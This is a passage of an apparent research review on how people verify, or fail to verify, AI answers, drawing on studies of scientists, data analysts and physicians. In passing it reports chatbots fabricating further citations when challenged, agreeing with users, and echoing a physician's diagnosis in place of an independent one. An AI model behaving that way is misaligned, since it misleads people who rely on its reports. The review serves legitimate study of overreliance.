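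Questioning the same chatbot again is also unreliable. A participant in Gautam and Choi's study recalled that when they told ChatGPT a citation did not exist, it apologized and gave more citations. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "repair literacy" for the skills students develop in diagnosing and recovering from such failures. Rephrasing a question may fix a bad answer, but only if the student has already noticed the error.

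### Redoing the work

Someone who doubts an AI's calculation can redo it without the AI. One participant in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT for an example of a formula, then checked the values in a programming environment.

There are many ways to check computer code, but scientists seem to rely mostly on simple ones. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzes 506 scientists' accounts of using AI for programming, collected in summer 2025. Nearly all the scientists worked in the United States, and most used ChatGPT. Each described one recent task and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable.

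| Method | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
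| Did the math by hand | 1.2% |
| Used a second AI | 0.4% |

Running code exposes errors that make it crash, but code can run without crashing and still calculate the wrong thing. Similarly, one scientist described a chart as "literally visually validated". Looking at a chart is enough to check a change of colors, but it may not reveal that half the data is missing.

Some scientists used stronger checks. One made two small data files with obvious right answers, then ran the AI's code on them. This took extra work, but it could reveal a wrong calculation even when the code ran without errors.

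Scientists' confidence in their own checking correlated with their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). It was not clearly related to which checking methods they reported or how many. The survey did not measure whether the code was correct, so some of this confidence may have been justified. But a scientist who trusts the AI may feel sure of a check that would miss most errors.

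Gu and colleagues watched 22 data analysts at a large software company check analyses that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. The analyses came from ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, a 2023 tool that writes and runs code. In one, the AI was asked how many items bought in November were later returned. It counted every unit returned, but the question was about the number of different products.

In 41 of 52 checks, the analysts started by reading the AI's explanation or code to find out what it had done. After noticing a possible problem, they often checked whether the data made sense.

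These two approaches suit different errors. When the AI listed the top-rated Nivea products, its steps looked reasonable, but it had missed some products listed under a separate brand, "Nivea Men". An analyst found the mistake by looking at the data table. In another task, two analysts noticed from the AI's explanation that it had carried out the steps in the wrong order.

Of the 52 analyses checked, 39 contained an error. The analysts noticed a possible problem in 34 checks, so they had no doubts about at least five of the faulty analyses. They could have missed more errors, because some of the 34 doubts may have been false alarms or may not have led them to the error. The conditions also favored catching errors, since the analysts had just seen an AI error in a tutorial and could work at their own pace.

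### Asking an expert

An expert can find a problem that isn't visible in the answer by asking about something the person did not think to mention. Hua and colleagues cite a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and asking about the illness matched the final accepted diagnosis.

Asking an expert is more expensive or slower than other checks, and people seem to do it rarely. Only 10 of the 506 scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' study mentioned asking another person. Experts also make mistakes, and physicians sometimes follow wrong AI advice. It may help to ask the expert the original question before mentioning the chatbot's answer, because a pharmacist who hears "Is this right?" may only consider whether the answer sounds plausible.

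### How often fact-checkers caught misleading claims

Thinh and colleagues measured how well people check claims when they have good tools. They recruited 22 participants through universities and research groups and asked them to read an article about the film industry. Participants could check the article against data on 1,724 films, using an automatic fact-checker, a chat assistant, a searchable table and a charting tool. The researchers had written the article to include three true claims, two misleading ones and one that the data could not settle.

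The researchers compared 79 of the participants' verdicts on these six claims with those of the automatic checker.

| Type of claim | Verdicts | Participants correct | Automatic checker correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 42 | 44 |
| Misleading | 29 | 15 | 12 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Participants correctly labeled 52 percent of the misleading items, compared with 41 percent for the checker. The difference is only three of 29 verdicts, and all 29 concern the same two claims, so it is weak evidence that people outperform the checker. Participants could also see the checker's verdicts and may have copied some of its mistakes.

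Participants got only three of the 45 verdicts on true claims wrong, so they were not just suspicious of everything. Their main problem was accepting misleading claims. Their confidence averaged 6.6 out of 7 across all the claims they judged true, including the misleading ones.

Most of the mistakes involved a claim that audiences prefer serious storytelling because dramas have the highest average rating. The statistic is correct, so a participant who charted average ratings would have confirmed it. To catch the error, participants had to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow, because ratings come only from people who chose to watch and rate each film.

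People may catch a different share of errors in chatbot answers, since these participants were checking an article and had the relevant data in front of them.

### Why people did worse than the AI they used

In the studies described so far, people had to find someone else's error. Members of the public who ask about symptoms also have to describe the problem and recognize the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 people. Hua and colleagues report that the AI models identified the correct condition in 94.9 percent of the medical scenarios when tested alone, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases.

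A high score for the AI alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well people will do with it. A person may leave out an important symptom, so that the AI never suggests the right condition. Or the AI may suggest it alongside others, and the person may choose the wrong one. Someone with little medical knowledge has few grounds for choosing between plausible conditions. Looking up each suggestion could help them choose, but it wouldn't make up for a symptom they never mentioned.

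Because trials take time to run and publish, the models in this 2026 trial were probably older than those people use now. Hua and colleagues' tests in July 2026 suggest that part of the problem remains. They wrote four cases in which a patient's first message made a possibly serious problem seem minor or gave little detail, and tried each on three models. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 replies gave self-care advice that early.

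These tests used scripted and simulated patients, so they don't show whether real people would now do better than in Bean and colleagues' trial. But they reveal a kind of error that ordinary checking can miss. The patient who blamed food poisoning could have looked up the advice about fluids and bland food and found that it was good for food poisoning. The danger came from the patient's diabetes and missed insulin, which neither the patient's message nor the models' replies had mentioned.

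### What a check needs to succeed

A check needs evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's answer. One analyst in a study by Gu and colleagues looked through the original data, but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what result to expect. The AI's result matched that expectation, so the analyst accepted a wrong answer. Working out the expected result from the data before reading the explanation would have been a better check.

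The person also has to know enough to recognize an error, though they don't always need to understand how the AI reached its answer. Another analyst had never used Python, the language of the AI's code, but worked out the necessary steps in a familiar database language and compared them with the AI's. Someone who can't do that needs a simpler source or an expert's help.

Finally, the claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it wrong. Many of Thinh and colleagues' participants broke complicated claims into parts they could test separately. The woman who takes warfarin could do the same with the chatbot's statement that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm. She can check the leaflet to see whether the two drugs interact. If it doesn't cover short-term use, she can ask the pharmacist whether a few days would be safe.

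## What physicians do with wrong AI advice

Physicians are better placed than most people to catch an AI's mistakes. They can check its answer against their training and the patient in front of them, and they usually remain responsible for the decision. If they still accept wrong answers, a patient with a leaflet is unlikely to do better. Researchers mostly study this with vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients, and often insert errors themselves so that they know where the errors are.

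### Planted errors in Lahore

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences gave 44 physicians six vignettes to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For each vignette, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put serious errors into three of the six for the other half.

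*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The scoring plan, in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, so physicians who chose the wrong diagnosis could still earn partial credit. On the main diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

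These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, the gap among them in the cases with errors was about 40 points.

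But the comparison group had good advice, so a physician who spots an error and discards the recommendation lacks that help and may score lower for that reason alone. How much lower depends on how much good advice raises scores, and this effect has differed between trials. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians with a language model scored 71.4 percent and those without one 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice raised scores that much in the Lahore trial, losing it would explain almost all of the 28-point gap in the faulty cases, and the errors might have done no further harm.

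Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a much smaller benefit. Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' median score only from 74 to 76 percent, although the model alone scored 92. If good advice helped as little in Lahore, nearly all of the gap there arose because bad advice misled physicians. A third group without AI would have shown which explanation was closer to the truth.

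Experiments that included an unaided baseline have found that wrong AI advice causes harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below what they achieved alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Without the AI's help, the readers found 71 percent of the cancers that it had missed, and with its help they found 39 percent. The wrong advice in Lahore therefore probably misled some physicians, but the 14 points don't measure how much.

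The trial also does not show that AI training is useless. Sánchez points out that every participant had received it and that untrained physicians might have done worse.

The Lahore scores also don't measure how often physicians accepted a wrong recommendation. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded acceptance directly in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, but 59 of their 68 participants were nurses and nine were physicians. Each participant judged 21 recommendations, of which 11 were wrong. They accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16.5 percent of the right ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about 1 and their criterion about 0.5, meaning they could tell good advice from bad to some extent but leaned toward accepting recommendations.

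Participants also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. The AI's record didn't justify this. Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right, yet they accepted 66 percent of its recommendations when only 48 percent were correct. However, only points were at stake, and the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which makes the participants look slightly more cautious than they were.

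### Whether a warning light made physicians more selective

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help physicians decide which AI advice to check closely. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained serious errors. All the physicians saw the recommendations, and half also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown to set their expectations. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

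Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This result is easier to interpret than the first trial's because both groups received the same recommendations, so neither lost the benefit of good advice.

If the cues made physicians check selectively, the gain should come mainly from the faulty cases. The average over all six fits several patterns:

| What the cues did | Change in faulty cases | Change in sound cases | Average change |
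|---|---|---|---|
| Made checking selective | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 |
| Improved all work equally | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| Made physicians warier of everything | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 |

Green lights could also have produced some of the gain by persuading physicians to accept sound advice they would otherwise have ignored. Separate scores for the faulty and sound cases would help determine how much, and Qazi and colleagues plan to release the participants' data when a journal publishes the article.

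Even if physicians improved only on the faulty cases, that wouldn't show that they had become better at recognizing errors. The three other models had already sorted the recommendations, so a physician could reject any with a red light without checking it. That may be a good way to avoid mistakes, but it relies on the models to detect them. The accuracy figure was the same for every recommendation, so it couldn't have helped physicians choose between them. It could only raise or lower their trust in general.

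The light probably also works better in the experiment than it would in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake on its own, a panel of similar models may make it too, as with the vomiting patient who had diabetes. The light may then be green for a dangerous answer.

### Mistakes the AI makes on its own

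In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of artificial errors by using the AI's own mistakes. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it had retrieved. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

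The researchers used Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3 percent of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6 percent of the time and gave it up 35.4 percent. These physicians were 29 percentage points more likely to change their answer for good advice than for bad, a much wider gap than in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment.

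The sources had a strong connection with both ratios:

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Reading the sources was a sensible check, because CORA was right on 93 percent of questions when most raters found support for its answer and on 66 percent when they didn't. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the ratings were the physicians' own, so a physician whom CORA had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously, even though the instructions said to judge support separately from correctness.

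Chanda and colleagues stress the danger of supported errors, but their figures also show that physicians often rejected correct advice. In the 219 decisions in the table, either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 (78 percent). The physicians' final answers were right in 141 (64 percent), so they would have done better on these questions by following CORA every time. Even when they found no supporting source, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases, and they followed it in only a third of those 50. Overall, they relied on CORA too little while still accepting too many of its errors, though this isn't evidence of carelessness, because they didn't know its record.

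Always following the AI would have been a bad policy in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. They first compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. By their estimate, the system's choices were better overall, but in two kinds of complex case its advantage shrank significantly and may have disappeared. Doctors who based their trust on the system's overall record would therefore have trusted it too much in the cases where they most wanted help.

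The researchers then gave complex vignettes to 228 US critical care physicians and had a panel of five sepsis experts score every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8 percent. Physicians without AI did so 47.1 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for those who saw a recommendation.

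Physicians responded differently to good and poor recommendations, but a count of accepted and rejected advice would miss this. The treatments formed a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the dose of blood-pressure drugs along the other. Seeing a recommendation made physicians more likely to choose that exact square (26.8 percent, up from 8.0), and this increase didn't differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose a neighboring square less often than they did unaided (21.3 percent instead of 48.7). When it was poor, they seemed to choose a neighboring square more often (38.8 percent instead of 25.5), and these neighbors were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

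Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They suggest that a single recommendation prompts physicians to reconsider the case, but there is little direct evidence for this. Of 158 physicians who wrote comments, seven said the AI made them think harder or look again. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

Physicians can adapt the AI's treatment advice because treatments can be given in different amounts. A physician who thinks the AI has recommended too much fluid can give less, but a choice between two diagnoses has no middle option.

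### Whether experience protects physicians

The best-known experiment on experience predates chatbots in the clinic. In a study published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, although the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all right. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

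| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists judged fewer than half of the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. As in the first Lahore trial, part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a right suggestion.

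The experiment was also designed to build up trust, with the AI's first ten suggestions all correct. A system that is wrong 30 percent of the time has about a 3 percent chance of getting its first ten suggestions right. The radiologists therefore saw a misleadingly good record, and some of their apparent overreliance was reasonable given that record.

Sánchez describes another experiment, in which physicians received the same wrong advice presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

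Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even larger gap between novices and experts. When their software gave a wrong suggestion about whether a child had autism, trainee clinicians were right 0 percent of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.7 percent. But the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such decisions, with trainees getting none of four right and trained clinicians four of six. The result agrees with Dratsch and colleagues' but adds little evidence because the sample is so small.

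Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran much larger experiments. They showed 623 members of the public photographs of moles and melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer), along with answers from an AI that was right on ten of every 12. The AI's help raised participants' accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. Written explanations from a language model made participants follow the AI more closely. With these explanations, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong.

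A separate group of 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, without a list of options. The AI's help raised the share they named correctly by about 21 percentage points, and its wrong answers barely affected them. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient because they can test an explanation against what they know.

That may be true, but these physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Unaided, they put the right disease first only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy by more than 11.5 percentage points. The public started near 70 percent and had much further to fall. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. More students than physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as getting wrong every case that the AI got wrong.

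This definition also includes people who don't know the answer. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and identifies 11.5 percent of diseases. On two cases in which the AI is wrong, that physician has a 78 percent chance of missing both and counting as deferential. So the students' higher rate may reflect weaker knowledge as well as greater willingness to follow the AI. The definition also helps explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Xu and colleagues treat that lower accuracy as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

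### Whether the AI or the physician should go first

Many researchers recommend that physicians form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Otherwise they may anchor on its answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing the order. In one version, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and could revise. In the other, they saw the suggestion from the start, then looked at the case again without it.

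Whether people saw the AI's advice before or after answering made no clear difference to final accuracy, for the public or physicians. But the share of deferential people was higher when they saw the AI first. Among the public, it was 8.4 points higher on average, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that received written explanations. The flaw in the definition affects both orders, so it doesn't explain the increase. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version of the paper that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, quotes Xu as saying the effect was visible "even among physicians". People who resist wrong advice after committing to an answer may therefore be less resistant if they see the advice first.

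In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found a result that seems to favor the opposite order. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a diagnosis from a customized version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the system then listed where the two diagnoses agreed and disagreed and commented on each. Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

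The two studies are compatible if seeing the AI first makes people follow it more whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a physician and an AI disagree 100 times, exactly one of them is right each time, and seeing the AI first makes the physician adopt its answer in an extra 10 percent of cases, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right in 80 of the disagreements, the physician gains eight right answers and loses two. If it is right in 50, the gains and losses cancel out. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI alone averaged 87 percent, well above the unaided physicians, so extra deference was likely to raise scores. Even so, among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (about 8 percent) and rose in 52 after they saw the AI's view.

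When the physician goes first, their opinion can also bias the AI's answer. The system had instructions to analyze each case independently, but in this order it had already received the physician's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. Some of the agreement that a physician sees in a second opinion may therefore come from the AI repeating the physician's own diagnoses. A physician who wants an independent check could decide on a diagnosis first, as Xu and colleagues recommend, but withhold it until the AI has answered.

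### From vignettes to practice

Research on medical AI has seldom measured whether clinicians rely on it appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published from 2015 to October 2025, of which 57 explicitly measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behavior and only six measured calibration, with some using more than one method. Ten of the 57 described overreliance or related biases such as automation bias. The review also describes underreliance, including dismissed alerts and reluctance to adopt a system, but doesn't count it separately. These figures therefore don't show how common overreliance is or whether it is a larger problem than underreliance.

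Experiments also contain far more errors than a useful medical system should make. The AI was wrong in half the faulty group's cases in Lahore, in 30 percent of Dratsch and colleagues' test cases and in just over half of Choudhury and colleagues'. When errors are rarer, the same habits do less harm and more good. Chanda and colleagues' physicians gained a right answer in 64 percent of the cases where CORA could correct them and lost one in 35 percent of the cases where it could mislead them. At those rates, physicians become more accurate as long as the first kind of case is at least 55 percent as common as the second. This calculation counts every error equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than mislabeling a rash.

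However, physicians may check advice less closely when errors are rare. Someone who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has much less reason to examine the next one closely than someone who has just found three errors in six cases, and the cost rule implies that checking less is often sensible. The experiments can therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice while understating how often a physician would accept a particular wrong answer.

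Physicians probably also have less time in practice. The Lahore physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, with no patients waiting. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy, and an accompanying editorial by Khera and colleagues warned that the usual time pressure would make such errors worse. But physicians in a clinic can also gather evidence that vignettes leave out, by asking another question, ordering a test or seeing whether the patient improves. Xu and colleagues' participants had only a photograph, without even the patient's age.

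*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been justified, so the figures don't necessarily show underreliance. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A clinician who dismissed every alert would have been right most of the time but would have learned nothing about the missed cases. Clinicians treating patients one at a time could not easily have worked out how unreliable the system was.

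The few studies in live care suggest that physicians don't simply copy an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which some physicians had a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A computer did little better than chance at telling these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They present this as strong evidence against direct copying. We would also expect these results if physicians ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments mostly matched what they would have written anyway.

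Sánchez summarizes a much larger study, a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists read mammograms either with AI support or in the standard way, with two readers. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If they had regularly overlooked cancers because the AI missed them, as in the eye-tracking experiment, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without, so any harm of this kind was no larger than the benefit from the cancers that AI helped radiologists find. The trial measured the combined result, so it doesn't show how often radiologists noticed that the AI was wrong.

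## How the way an AI answers affects checking

Seeing an AI's answer can greatly reduce how much people search for themselves. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Participants without an AI reported searching the web on 92.9 percent of questions, compared with 19.1 percent for those who saw an AI's answer. The AI was wrong half the time, and participants who saw its answers got fewer questions right than those without it (63.9 percent compared with 74.2).

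Several features of chatbot answers discourage doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues list confident phrasing, citations and tidy structure that imitate an expert, and a tendency to agree with the user. Warmth may have the same effect, since Yazan and colleagues' friendly chatbot made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

Other features of an answer give people a reason to check it. These features are most useful when they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because people then focus their checking on likely errors. A feature that appears equally often with both can only make people more or less cautious in general.

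### Hedged answers

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three groups saw the same AI answers, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. One group saw them without hedges. For the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

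People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8 percent of questions right, compared with 63.9 percent for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9 percent right, a gain that could be due to chance. An exploratory breakdown helps explain these results. The last column of the table converts the percentages into sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

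| Group and type of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.9 |

A first-person hedge seems mainly to have made people more cautious. It increased rejections of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by only 3, but sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed. Sensitivity fell after an impersonal hedge.

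First-person hedges prompted some checking. People reported searching the web for 34.1 percent of the hedged answers and 23.0 percent of the unhedged ones. Even when an answer had no hedge, the group shown first-person hedges rejected more wrong answers than the group shown no hedges. Seeing a few hedges may have made these people more careful throughout, though the groups may have differed by chance.

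Participants probably checked sources less often than they reported. They said they had read the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of answers, but the software recorded a click for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources, as one participant described doing.

How certain an answer sounds can strongly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on a model's answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent when it began "I am certain it's". The percentages suggest only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But if people respond to chatbots in this way, they have much less reason to check a wrong answer when the chatbot sounds certain.

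### When the stated confidence is wrong

Confidence expressed in words is harder to test for calibration than a percentage. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) generated sentences that gave the same answer with different levels of confidence and had people annotate them. Researchers can use such annotations to convert a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" into a number and compare it with how often the model is right.

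*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* points out that models' estimates of their own uncertainty are often overconfident, even when the answer is wrong. Part of the problem may be that a model's wording doesn't convey all the information it has about its own reliability. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

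*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do when the confidence an AI shows is misleading. The 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. It was reversed on seven and medium on the other five.

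Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence labels matched whether its answers were right, but by only 2 points where the labels were backward. Underconfidence seems to explain much of the difference. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one with low confidence, they kept their own answer far more often than they switched. Some people gave up a right answer when the AI was highly confident in a wrong one, but more kept theirs. People also had few right answers to give up, since participants in a pilot study solved only about 26 percent of the puzzles alone.

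These results exaggerate what better calibration could achieve. A well-calibrated AI that is 90 percent sure is still wrong one time in ten, but the matching labels in this experiment were never misleading. The experiment therefore compared labels that were always right with labels that were always wrong, and real systems will fall in between. The two sets of labels also appeared on different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard. The experiment measured reliance rather than checking, so it doesn't show whether a low-confidence label would lead people to consult another source.

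### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

A long answer can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so a single confidence score may not help people decide what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three ways of showing uncertainty with showing none. The researchers gave 192 US graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and prewritten answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third uncertain words highlighted in red.

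Highlighting words made people more likely to agree with the AI, by about 6 percentage points over the baseline for both right and wrong answers. So a display intended to encourage caution seems to have made the AI more persuasive in general. One reason may be that the highlighting showed how likely the model was to choose each word. Those probabilities can be low for a true statement that could be phrased in two ways, and high for a false one.

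People who saw a score for each reasoning step used web search to check 24.7 percent of answers, compared with 34.2 percent in the baseline group. They checked 33.9 percent of the wrong answers this way, about the same as the baseline group's overall rate, but only 15.7 percent of the right ones. The scores may therefore have helped them skip mainly the searches they didn't need.

But these people were neither more accurate nor faster than the baseline group. To improve accuracy, a display would have to get people to check wrong answers more often, or to check more effectively, and this one did neither. The study also recorded clicks on the AI's links, but the published click rates are inconsistent, so the searches are better evidence.

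### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually add some explanation to an answer, and many also link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of each feature in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people yes-or-no or two-choice questions about surprising facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers with an explanation, with three sources, with both or with neither. Half the answers were wrong.

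| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as we would expect if sources helped people tell the two apart. In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

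The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how accurate the AI is. If people responded in the same way to a more accurate AI, sources alone would lead to more right final answers than an explanation alone only if the AI was right less than about 75 percent of the time. If it was right 90 percent of the time, people would get 74 percent of questions right with both features, 72 percent with an explanation alone and 69 percent with sources alone. They would get 90 percent right by always accepting the AI's answer.

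The software recorded no source clicks from 189 of the 308 participants, while 45 opened at least one source on every question that had them. People were no more likely to click when the AI was wrong, so the clicks give no sign of selective checking.

When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer in 63 percent of cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have skimmed the page or missed the relevant passage. People who open sources may also be more careful in general, in which case the sources themselves helped less than these figures suggest.

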